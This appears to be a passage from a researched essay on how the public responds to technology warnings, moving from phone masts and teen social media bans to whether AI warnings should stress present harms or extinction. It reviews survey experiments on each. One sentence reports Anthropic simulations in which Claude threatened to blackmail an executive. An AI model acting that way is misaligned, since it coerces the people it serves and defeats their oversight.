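Mobile phones were useful to almost everyone who bought one. The predicted harm was brain damage, especially in children, from the electromagnetic fields of phones and their masts. In 2000, an expert group in the United Kingdom concluded that the balance of evidence showed no adverse health effects, but it still recommended caution until scientists knew more. Officials therefore warned and reassured the public at the same time.

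People kept buying phones, and the number of users rose every year. Governments still took precautions, mostly over phone masts. Switzerland tightened its exposure limits, the Netherlands involved residents in choosing sites, and the United Kingdom published the locations and technical details of its masts. Officials expected these measures to calm people.

In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) tested this expectation in two experiments at the University of Innsbruck in Austria. In the first, 246 students and employees read a short text saying that there was a debate about "electrosmog" and that an international commission considered existing limits adequate. One group read only this text. Other groups also read about a precaution: advice to keep exposure as low as possible, demands to keep masts away from places such as schools and hospitals, or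 the Swiss decision to cut limits tenfold in some areas. Everyone then rated on a seven-point scale how threatened they felt.

All three groups that read about a precaution felt more threatened than the group that did not. The difference was statistically significant for the school and hospital text and the Swiss text, and just short of significant for the advice to minimise exposure. The groups had not differed in their earlier ratings of six other risks, including smoking and nuclear power, so chance differences between them probably don't explain the result. The precaution texts had a modest effect, accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. Half of the participants also read that some scientists doubted whether current protection was enough, and this made no detectable difference. Telling people about a precaution may therefore worry them more than telling them about the uncertainty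 that justifies it.

In the second experiment, 84 people read the same basic text, and some also read that local authorities wanted residents to help choose mast sites. Those who read the extra information felt slightly more threatened, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Their trust that the authorities were protecting public health was lower by roughly 0.5 SD, although with so few people the true effect might be much smaller.

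Feeling more threatened after reading about a precaution may be reasonable. A reader who learns that Switzerland has cut its limits tenfold also learns that officials take the danger seriously. Both samples were mostly young, nobody measured phone use, and participants gave their ratings straight after reading. According to *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* (2018), most later studies also found that messages about precautions raise perceived risk. In one study, however, brochures about electromagnetic fields tended to raise perceived risk whether or not they mentioned precautions, so reading about radiation at all may be enough to raise it.

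Gaskell and colleagues say that people accepted a possible future problem because phones were so useful. But phone owners would have behaved the same way if they had agreed with the expert group that the risk was probably small. Masts are different because the people living beside one have not chosen the exposure and would get a signal from a mast further away.

### Children, smartphones and social media

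Children use social media for entertainment and to keep up with their friends. A child who quits alone loses touch with the friends who stay on it, so quitting is a bigger sacrifice than switching from spray to roll-on deodorant.

In 2017 the American psychologist Jean Twenge linked smartphones to a steep rise in depression among US teenagers that had begun around 2012, as the phones were becoming common. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made a fuller case in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). Many researchers dispute that smartphones caused the rise, because two trends can rise together without one causing the other. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. A small average effect can hide serious harm to a minority, and experiments in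 which people quit social media test cause better than surveys do.

Parents were receptive, since many had watched their own children with a phone. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, has said that he took up the issue after his wife read Haidt's book and told him to act. Australia's national parliament passed a law in November 2024, and since December 2025 the large platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. The adults who wanted the law could keep their own accounts, so its passage is not evidence that a warning persuaded users.

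Children's behaviour changed only modestly after Australia's ban. Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports data from the country's online safety regulator showing that account ownership fell from 52% to 42%, but more than eight in ten were still using social media three months after the ban began. The News International's *Australia's teen social media ban fails, 85% still online* (2026) reports a similar result from a *British Medical Journal* study of 408 teenagers, in which 85% of those aged 12 to 15 were still on the platforms. Some of this use is legal, because the law covers accounts and a child can watch YouTube without one. Three months is also too short to judge a rule that might mainly affect children who have not yet joined.

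Explanations for the ban's weak result differ. Moon (2026), in *Australia's social media ban may not be that effective, study finds*, reports that the study attributed it to age checks that rely on what users say about themselves. The Australian government accuses the platforms of complying slowly to put other countries off, according to CNA's *Australia's social media ban turns one, but most teens are still online* (2026). A market research survey covered in AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) found that children were also moving to services such as Discord and YouTube Kids. These services are easy substitutes but may have some of the same faults as the banned platforms, whereas a pump spray releases no CFCs.

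### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Ease of substitution | Visibility of harm | Who would bear it | Time from first warning to action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aerosol sprays | Easy (pumps, roll-ons, other propellants) | Invisible at first, but skin cancer was familiar | Everyone, including people who never used sprays | 4 years to the US ban, 13 to the Montreal Protocol |
| GM food | Easy (ordinary food) | None seen | Shoppers and the environment | About 2 years from first imports in the EU; no similar halt in the US |
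| Mobile phones | Hard | None seen | Users and people living near masts | Official precautions by 2000; no limit on use |
| Children's social media | Hard while friends stay | Parents see distress but not its cause | Children | About 8 years in Australia (2017 to 2025) |

The last column depends on the starting date chosen. People worried about children and screens long before 2017, and scientists have debated the safety of altering genes since the 1970s.

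Users' behaviour best fits how easily they could do without the product. Americans gave up CFC sprays and Europeans refused GM food, while phone owners and teenagers carried on. But products that are easy to replace usually give people little they can't get elsewhere, so we can't tell from four cases whether ease of replacement or small benefit explains the behaviour. Europeans who kept buying CFC sprays don't fit either explanation.

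Comparing uses of the same technology removes some of the differences between cases. Americans gave up CFC sprays but kept their refrigerators, which contained the same chemicals. The availability of substitutes may explain the difference, but Molina and Rowland had also asked people to boycott sprays, and home refrigeration accounted for less than 1% of worldwide releases, so giving up sprays and keeping refrigerators was also the sensible response.

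These four cases cannot show how often warnings succeed. People remember them because they became large public disputes, and a warning that everyone ignored may have left little trace. Other cases might suggest different lessons, such as nuclear power, where accidents changed the argument, or the year 2000 computer problem, which had a fixed deadline. The effect of a warning is also hard to separate from the effects of each country's press, firms and politics, because no one assigned the warnings at random.

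A few cases can still refute a general claim. People sometimes change their habits over a harm nobody has yet seen, as they did when warned that spray cans could damage the ozone layer. But a sound scientific warning is not always enough, because Europeans in the 1970s were largely indifferent to the same evidence. The public's response is also a poor guide to whether a warning is right, since Europeans largely ignored this danger and then rejected GM food, in which scientific assessments had found no special risk.

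## Should a warning lead with present harms or with catastrophe?

Molina and Rowland had one harm to warn about, and anyone who used a spray can could picture it. People who warn about AI have several, and they have to decide which to mention first. Some are present harms, meaning harms that are already occurring or widely expected soon, such as lost jobs, privacy breaches and damage to children. The most extreme is human extinction. This choice is a matter of framing, or which aspect of an issue a message puts first, and framing can change people's opinions even when the facts stay the same.

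The dispute over this choice is confusing because it mixes the question of which harms deserve attention with the question of which warnings an audience will listen to.

### Three positions

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for starting with present harms. Two of its four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public over AI. They take the risk of extinction seriously and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, but they think this makes them unusual. They argue that most people avoid reminders of their own death and so dismiss a message like "everyone dies". They also argue that most people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario where AI speeds up its own improvement seems far-fetched. Finally, people engage best with things they can connect to their own lives,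 which is hard with an AI takeover because nobody has lived through one.

Losing a job or a child is easier to imagine than a catastrophe, so Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns to start with harms like these. They expect such campaigns to make AI a more prominent issue and push politicians into requiring safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for harm. Laws like these would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that a campaign might instead achieve only something like age limits for chatbots.

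FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) gives partly similar advice. It recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm and explaining how people can design AI to reduce bias. The institute ran survey experiments with 7,867 US adults between July 2022 and March 2023, in which some people read a short message and a control group read nothing. Every message was about what AI is or how it can be biased, so the results can't show whether bias makes a better opening than extinction.

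Others think a warning should state the worst case plainly. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that such warnings deserve to be taken seriously even by people who find them unlikely, because the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the real chance was about 1 in 100. With eight billion lives at stake, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial flying, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the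 risk that can be safely ignored.

Applied as plain arithmetic, the rule would be far stricter than that. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing seven people is an expected loss of 0.00007 lives. For eight billion people, the same expected loss allows a chance of only about 1 in 114 trillion. A rule that strict could forbid almost anything if somebody imagined a large enough disaster, an objection philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that people have to rely on expert judgment in practice, and that the chances claimed for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%.

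Supporters of plain speaking can also argue that different harms need different remedies. A government that worries about unemployment might pay for retraining, which does nothing to keep advanced AI under human control. If politicians never hear about the worst case, they have little reason to choose the measures that might prevent it.

The third position is that talk of catastrophe does damage. "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, compares such talk to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues. It also argues that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulating the industry. Price quotes the editorial and replies that people can care about both kinds of risk and that good regulation has to deal with both, although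 he accepts that time and money are limited.

The editors and the Seismic paper both recommend that campaigners talk about present harms. The editors did so because they did not regard extinction as a serious subject, whereas the Seismic paper treats it as so serious that campaigners should approach it indirectly.

Price's principle shows at most that an unlikely catastrophe deserves somebody's attention. Whether a campaigner should open with it depends on how audiences respond, which researchers can measure. But if people respond better to warnings about jobs, that doesn't mean job losses are the greater danger.

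### Does warning of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction objection in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned participants to a control group that saw no headlines or to one of three groups that saw five AI headlines with their opening text. The headlines described existential threats, immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, or benefits, depending on the group. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

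Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause each of several harms or be capable of causing it ("capability"), how likely the harm was within ten years ("likelihood"), and how significant it would be if it happened ("impact"). If reading about catastrophe distracts people, those who read the existential headlines should rate present harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the effect of these headlines. The p-values are adjusted for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested, and values below 0.05 count as statistically significant.

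| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change against control | Adjusted p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability, existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential harm | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential harm | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, present harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, present harm | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
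| Capability, present harm | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, present harm | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, present harm | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, present harm | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, present harm | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes for present harms is a fall. In the May experiment, people who had read about catastrophe thought that present harms would matter less, but the result was just short of significance and did not recur in June. The June p-values imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point ratings is unlikely. So there is little sign that reading five headlines about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs, and some sign, from February, that it makes them think AI is more dangerous overall.

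The headlines slightly raised the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. The increase was 6–7% of the length of the five-point scale. On the ten-point scale it was about 3%, and was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment.

In every group, people rated existential harm as less likely than present harm. More surprisingly, they rated its impact, if it occurred, as about the same as that of present harms or of AI's benefits. Taken literally, these ratings mean that the end of humanity would matter about as much as a wave of misinformation. The rating scale may partly explain this, since someone who gives mass unemployment a 9 can rate extinction only one point higher. Some people may also rate an event's impact lower because they can't believe it will happen. Either way, the result is a reason not to assume that the size of a catastrophe will persuade people.

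The experiments show that one person can hold both worries after a few minutes of reading, but not that institutions can act on both. A respondent can rate extinction risk higher without rating bias lower, whereas newspapers have limited space, regulators have limited staff and foundations have limited money. Much of the distraction objection is about these limits. To test it, researchers would have to follow news coverage, research grants and parliamentary hearings before and after a burst of extinction warnings. The *Nature* editors' other claim, that such warnings weaken the case for regulation, would need a separate test.

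Hoes and Gilardi's paper therefore has a broader title than its evidence supports. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said only that talking about long-term risks doesn't necessarily make people less alert to present ones. Gilardi added that the public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

### Which theme do people say would move them?

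On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested their own advice on 1,063 Americans, aiming to find which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition. They used 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly picked messages each time.

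Jobs was the highest-scoring theme, followed by children, whose three messages all did consistently well. Weapons of mass destruction scored moderately. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six themes.

This test could only rank the messages because it forced people to choose among them. A message gained when people picked it as best and lost when they picked it as worst, and a score of zero means the two happened equally often. Gains and losses cancel out across the 18 messages, so some theme had to finish last even if every message would have moved people a good deal. Jobs may have come first because people were already worried about them, as 57% were in Seismic's earlier survey of five countries.

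Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the ranking of these 18 sentences is fairly precise. The ranking of the themes is much less precise, because each theme had only three sentences. For example, one mental health message was a line from someone who had found AI a good therapist until it made them "doubt what's even real anymore". Respondents disliked it so much that it lowered the theme's average, which was zero without it. A differently worded sentence about extinction might also have changed that theme's position. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a few of the possible messages.

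They also had a stake in the outcome because they had a strategy to recommend, and they were responsible for the messages on both sides. The ranking may still be right, but the test would be more convincing if people who favour extinction warnings had supplied the extinction messages.

The team's focus groups cast doubt on the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared a lot about jobs but seldom connected their own prospects with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A warning about jobs might therefore lead people to retrain without leading them to contact their representatives. Even so, existential risk came last or second-last in most groups, and that result is hard to dismiss. When people see one sentence about extinction beside one about their job or their children, they say the extinction sentence would move them less.

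### Does talk of death make people turn away?

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the weakness of extinction messages partly by terror management theory. The theory holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and worldview, so they play down or reject whatever reminded them. Trippenbach and colleagues infer this explanation from other subjects and say they have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI.

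Some of their own examples fit it badly. The stories they think reach the public best are about teenagers who killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. When news of one such death, that of 16-year-old Adam Raine, spread in August 2025, searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed low. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are also about death, did better than those about existential risk. They also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with changing opinion and policy. They explain its success by familiarity, since people knew the pictures of Hiroshima and millions had lived through the Second World War. That is plausible, but it means the obstacle is unfamiliarity and has little to do with death.

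If talk of mass death repelled people, that reaction should also appear in experiments where they read about it. Hoes and Gilardi didn't find it, and their headlines about existential risk made people think a catastrophe more possible. Hou, Hao and colleagues used much longer texts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, as something that "thinks" or "decides", changes what people believe about it. It made little difference to the 718 people who read neutral articles. To check that reading could shift opinions at all in one sitting, the researchers gave another group a packet they called "Doomsday", and 97 people read it and passed a comprehension test.

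The packet contained an excerpt from an academic overview of catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* report on AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about the technology, and an account by the AI company Anthropic of simulations in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading it. Hou and colleagues judged the changes with Bayes factors. A factor of 10 in favour of a change means that the answers are ten times as likely if opinions moved as if they didn't.

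After reading the packet, people thought AI's effect on society was worse (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less confidence that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor about 37). Their views on whether AI will replace human workers hardly changed. The result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive, which is odd because loss of control is close to the packet's main subject.

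A huge Bayes factor shows that a change is almost certain but doesn't directly measure its size. The study compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, although the people who read neutral articles could have served as a comparison group. The questions about safety testing and loss of control were different before and after, so the wording may explain part of any change in those answers. The question about society was the same both times, which makes that result the most trustworthy. Still, the packet mixed present and future dangers (one of Hinton's immediate worries was false information online), so we can't tell which of them caused the change.

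Hou and colleagues expected alarming texts to have an effect partly because of an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025. In May 2024, its researchers gave some Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, others a matching article on its risks, and a control group only a short definition. The risk article covered present or near harms, such as pupils who no longer learn to write, surveillance, and mistakes by unfeeling machines. It lowered people's view of AI's future impact on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, while the benefits article raised it by only 0.40.

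The risk article also reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points and increased support for federal regulation by 0.21. Its readers became more inclined to think that science creates new problems as it solves old ones, so a warning about one technology may reduce goodwill toward science in general. The article on benefits did not reduce support for regulation.

These are large effects for a short text. If answers had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which is typical of seven-point scales, 0.80 points would be roughly half a standard deviation. But the survey removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group, which had no article to read, ended up with 1,330 people, while the two reading groups had 829 and 877. If the groups started at equal size, about a third of the people assigned an article dropped out, and the patient readers who remained may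 be easier to persuade.

A much shorter warning had far less effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021) tested a one-sentence warning that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read it, 58% among those who read no such sentence, and 59% among those who read a sentence about social progress. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. The two experiments differ in year, length and subject, so comparing them can't show whether extinction is a weaker theme or one sentence is too little. Studies that test single arguments in more detail provide better evidence on that question.

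None of these studies found that people who read about catastrophe became calmer about AI. But the participants were all paid to read, so the studies can't show how many people would normally avoid a frightening message by not clicking on it. The low number of searches for "AI extinction" might reflect avoidance, as Trippenbach and colleagues suspect. It might equally mean that people don't believe the claim, find it dull, or have already heard as much about it as they want to.

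### Fear works better with a remedy

Health campaigners have worried for over seventy years that frightening messages can backfire. Such messages, known as fear appeals, describe a threat in order to change what people think or do. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts that in 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described three ways people defend themselves against a message that makes them anxious. They may stop paying attention, turn on the person delivering it, or forget and play down what they heard.

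The psychologist Kim Witte later tried to predict when people act on a warning and when they become defensive. Her theory, the Extended Parallel Process Model, has two steps, which *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* applies to drivers. A driver who sees a film about a crash first judges how bad such a crash would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If she thinks it wouldn't be very bad or isn't very likely, she ignores the film. If the threat seems serious, she gets frightened and moves on to efficacy, the belief that a remedy works and that one can carry it out. If she thinks that putting the phone away would keep her safe and that she can manage it, she does so. If she doesn't, she may get rid of the fear by deciding that she is good at texting while driving.

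Witte called the useful response to a frightening message danger control and the defensive one fear control. According to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, fear control can mean avoiding the message, rejecting it or minimising the threat. Witte's model therefore predicts that making a message more frightening without adding a remedy can make it less effective.

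The evidence supports the first half of that prediction, that remedies help, better than the second. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 groups, about 27,000 people. Compared with a milder message or none, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 SD on average. At that size, about 58 times in 100, a random person who got the frightening message would be further in the intended direction than a random person who didn't. The effect was about 0.4 SD when the message also told people what they could do. Messages without a remedy still had an effect of about 0.2 SD, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. Fear appeals also seem to do better when they ask for a single act, such as getting vaccinated, than for something people have to keep doing, as *Misinformation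 lingers in memory* notes.

Individual studies have found that warnings can backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment in which Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people pictures of sick children to make the risks of not vaccinating vivid. The pictures increased belief in the false claim that vaccines cause autism. A possible reason is that they made people think about sick children in general, and some of those people were already worried about autism. Similarly, a warning about AI that uses a general image of danger may alarm listeners about a different danger from the one intended.

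Experts still disagree about whether fear appeals work on average. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents argue that frightening messages trigger defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases, while supporters point to improvements in attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, but the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* notes that some critics also think it is wrong to frighten people on purpose, whatever the effect.

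Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that a flipchart with a fear appeal led to no more tetanus vaccinations than one without. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* combined 13 driving experiments and found that threatening messages frighten people (a correlation of 0.64). But it also cites psychologists who argue that fear alone doesn't determine whether someone will sell their shares, listen to the weather report or start running.

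### Harms that nobody can avert alone

Almost all this research is about dangers that a person can reduce by her own actions, like driving more carefully or getting a vaccine. Nobody can prevent human extinction that way. It would take something like a law or an international agreement, which an ordinary person could support with a vote, a letter or a donation. A warning would have to persuade her both that the law would work and that her support would help it pass. Witte's model implies that a frightened listener who lacks either belief is more likely to decide that the danger is exaggerated.

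Terror management theory also predicts that people will dismiss extinction warnings, but the two theories imply different advice for campaigners. If people are repelled by the mention of death, campaigners should talk about something else, but if they are repelled by the lack of a remedy, campaigners can talk about extinction as long as they also offer something to do about it. The health research gives more support to offering a remedy because it measured the effect of doing so, though for risks to individuals.

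Hou and colleagues' Doomsday packet may have had the wrong effect by this standard. It made people more negative about AI and less confident in safety testing, one of the remedies regulators might use. Hou and colleagues did not ask about support for other measures, so it is unclear whether these readers concluded that AI needs much stricter control or that nothing will help.

Present harms don't always come with a remedy either. A clerk can't stop her employer from automating the office, but she can retrain, which may be why the focus groups talked about retraining. A parent can take away a phone, which might help explain why messages about children did well in the Seismic test. But people can also stop using a chatbot as a therapist, and messages about mental health did poorly, so efficacy is at best part of the explanation for that ranking.

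The spray-can boycott suggests that people will sometimes act against a harm they can't avert alone, since one household's switch to a roll-on had no measurable effect on the ozone layer. But switching required almost no sacrifice and was plainly connected to the harm. People worried about AI have no equivalent, because giving up a chatbot means losing something useful and has no clear effect on the risk of extinction.

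Researchers could test whether a remedy makes extinction warnings more effective by randomly giving people a warning about either jobs or extinction, with or without a specific law and a way to support it. None of the AI experiments above varied the remedy. To detect a 0.1 SD difference in how much the remedy helps each warning, researchers would need about 3,100 people in each of the four groups, or around 12,500 in all, slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

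## Does explaining the danger in detail change minds?

A sentence saying that AI could end humanity leaves out how that would happen. If people dismiss the danger because they can't see the steps leading to it, a fuller explanation should persuade more of them. Much science communication is based on the same hope, that the public will agree with experts once it knows the facts. This is easiest to test on a subject most people know nothing about, such as nanotechnology in 2006. Nanotechnology means making materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules.

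### The same facts, opposite conclusions

Around the time of *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), more than 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the technology. In a survey of about 1,500 people, 81% of those familiar with it thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. One might infer from this that support will grow as people learn more, which the paper calls the familiarity hypothesis.

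In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) tested whether detailed information about nanotechnology changes people's views of its risks and benefits. All 1,862 participants, who were Americans, read a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. About 350 of them also read a paragraph on benefits, such as stronger materials and new treatments for disease, and a paragraph on risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then rated whether the risks or the benefits would be greater, from 1 (risks much greater) to 4 (benefits much greater).

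The average was 2.66 without the two paragraphs and 2.65 with them, so the information seemed to have had no effect. But the researchers had also asked 30 questions about people's values. One set measured whether people accept differences of rank (hierarchical) or want more equality (egalitarian), and the other whether they put individual freedom (individualist) or the community (communitarian) first.

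| Values | Definition only | With balanced information | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical individualist | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

The information widened the gap between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians from 0.08 to 0.24 points and reversed its direction. Kahan and colleagues attribute this to cultural cognition, in which people find it easier to believe that something they admire is also safe. When reading about stain-resistant clothing, someone who admires business sees progress, while someone who distrusts business notices the particles.

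These are small differences on a four-point scale, and the informed groups probably averaged fewer than 100 people each. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find a difference in the predicted direction. The split between values is plausible but not firmly established. The evidence against the familiarity hypothesis is stronger. People who had known little about nanotechnology were no more favourable after reading about it (2.51 in both conditions). Those who already knew about it were also less worried about guns, mad cow disease and gay marriage, which learning about nanotechnology can't explain. The Cultural Cognition Project concluded that commentators who expected knowledge to bring support had confused cause and effect, because people who like new technology are the ones who read about it. Similarly, a poll showing that people who have read a lot about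 AI risk worry more about it doesn't establish that the reading caused the worry.

Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, describe a later experiment on framing, which kept the balanced information but varied which use of nanotechnology it emphasised. Emphasising consumer goods made individualists more favourable to nanotechnology, and egalitarians and communitarians more worried about it. Emphasising pollution monitoring had the reverse effect. Emphasising that nanotechnology could remove arsenic from groundwater or protect against biological weapons made people think nanotechnology itself was riskier, apparently because their anxiety about arsenic and weapons spread to it.

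People also form opinions on subjects they know nothing about. About nine in ten people in the 2006 survey gave a view of nanotechnology's risks and benefits after reading only the definition. In other experiments, on carbon nanotubes and genetically modified food, facts had no more influence on opinions than background factors such as values did, and arguments with facts attached were little more persuasive than arguments without them. Once people had formed a clear opinion, they interpreted new facts to suit it. A detailed warning therefore probably has a better chance of persuading people before they have made up their minds, although the nanotechnology readers hadn't had long to do so and their values still divided them.

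### Facts that answer a person's own reasons

Facts can change minds even when people seem immovable. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and to say why. A chatbot then argued against the theory with evidence that addressed those reasons. In one experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale, compared with a drop of 1.4 points among people who talked to the chatbot about something unrelated. A single message written for the individual, without any conversation, lowered belief by 11.8 points.

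In another experiment, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The normal version lowered belief by 10.9 points. When they told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points. When they told it to be brief, its replies were half as long and belief fell by 13.8 points, which is not significantly different from the normal version. Even the brief conversations contained nearly 600 words and about 18 factual claims from the chatbot, so this doesn't show that a slogan would work as well.

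Much of the difference in results may arise because the nanotechnology paragraphs were the same for everybody and gave both sides, whereas the chatbot replied to each person and argued one way. The size of the chatbot's effect is also a poor guide to what a warning of catastrophe from AI could achieve, because many conspiracy theories are claims about the past that evidence can refute, and such a warning has no past cases to draw on.

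### Ten arguments and a text about music

In 2024, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, tested arguments about catastrophic AI risk on the public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes four small polls of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main one. People first estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. Each then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the estimate again. One of the eleven was a control, which said that AI might contribute a lot to making music. The poll introduced it like the others.

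In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. If people who changed their answers were equally likely to go either way, a gap this wide would appear about one time in fifteen. The average estimate rose by 1.3 percentage points for the ten real arguments. The poll also had no group that gave two estimates without reading anything in between, so it gives only weak evidence that the arguments persuaded anybody.

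Some of the differences between people's two answers were surely noise rather than changes of mind. Someone who thinks the chance is "about a quarter" might set a slider to 24%, forget the number, and set it to 28% two minutes later. These slips go in both directions, so they largely cancel out in the average, but they increase the number of people who seem to have moved. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for being compelling and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

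The answer format also affected the results. Some people typed a number, some used a slider, and some chose from buttons covering ranges such as 5–25%. With buttons, a change from 6% to 24% doesn't register, but a change from 24% to 26% counts as a move to the next range. People using buttons also gave lower estimates before reading anything, perhaps because the options "under 1%" and "1–5%" made a low answer seem acceptable. Across all formats, the average starting estimate was 24% and the median was 11%, but both figures are hard to interpret without knowing how the question was asked.

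The music text ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, as one would hope, but third from the top for being compelling. People may have meant that it made a compelling case for AI in music. AI Impacts thought the music text's results looked a lot like those of the real arguments, which suggests that the ratings are a poor guide to which arguments persuade. The ranking by change in estimate isn't much more reliable, because if the arguments were shared out evenly, about 45 people read each one and only about 16 of them changed their answer. In that ranking, arguments about people misusing power or events moving too fast did best, ahead of those about AI as a rival species. The argument from expert opinion did worst, perhaps because it gave a 5% chance of extinction and many readers had started with a higher estimate.

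### An hour at Harvard

A longer explanation had a clearer effect, though on a very different audience. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and took audience questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 who completed surveys both before and after the event.

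Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it, a far more lopsided split than in the AI Impacts poll. People who said they had known little about the subject changed their estimates most.

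| Knowledge before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

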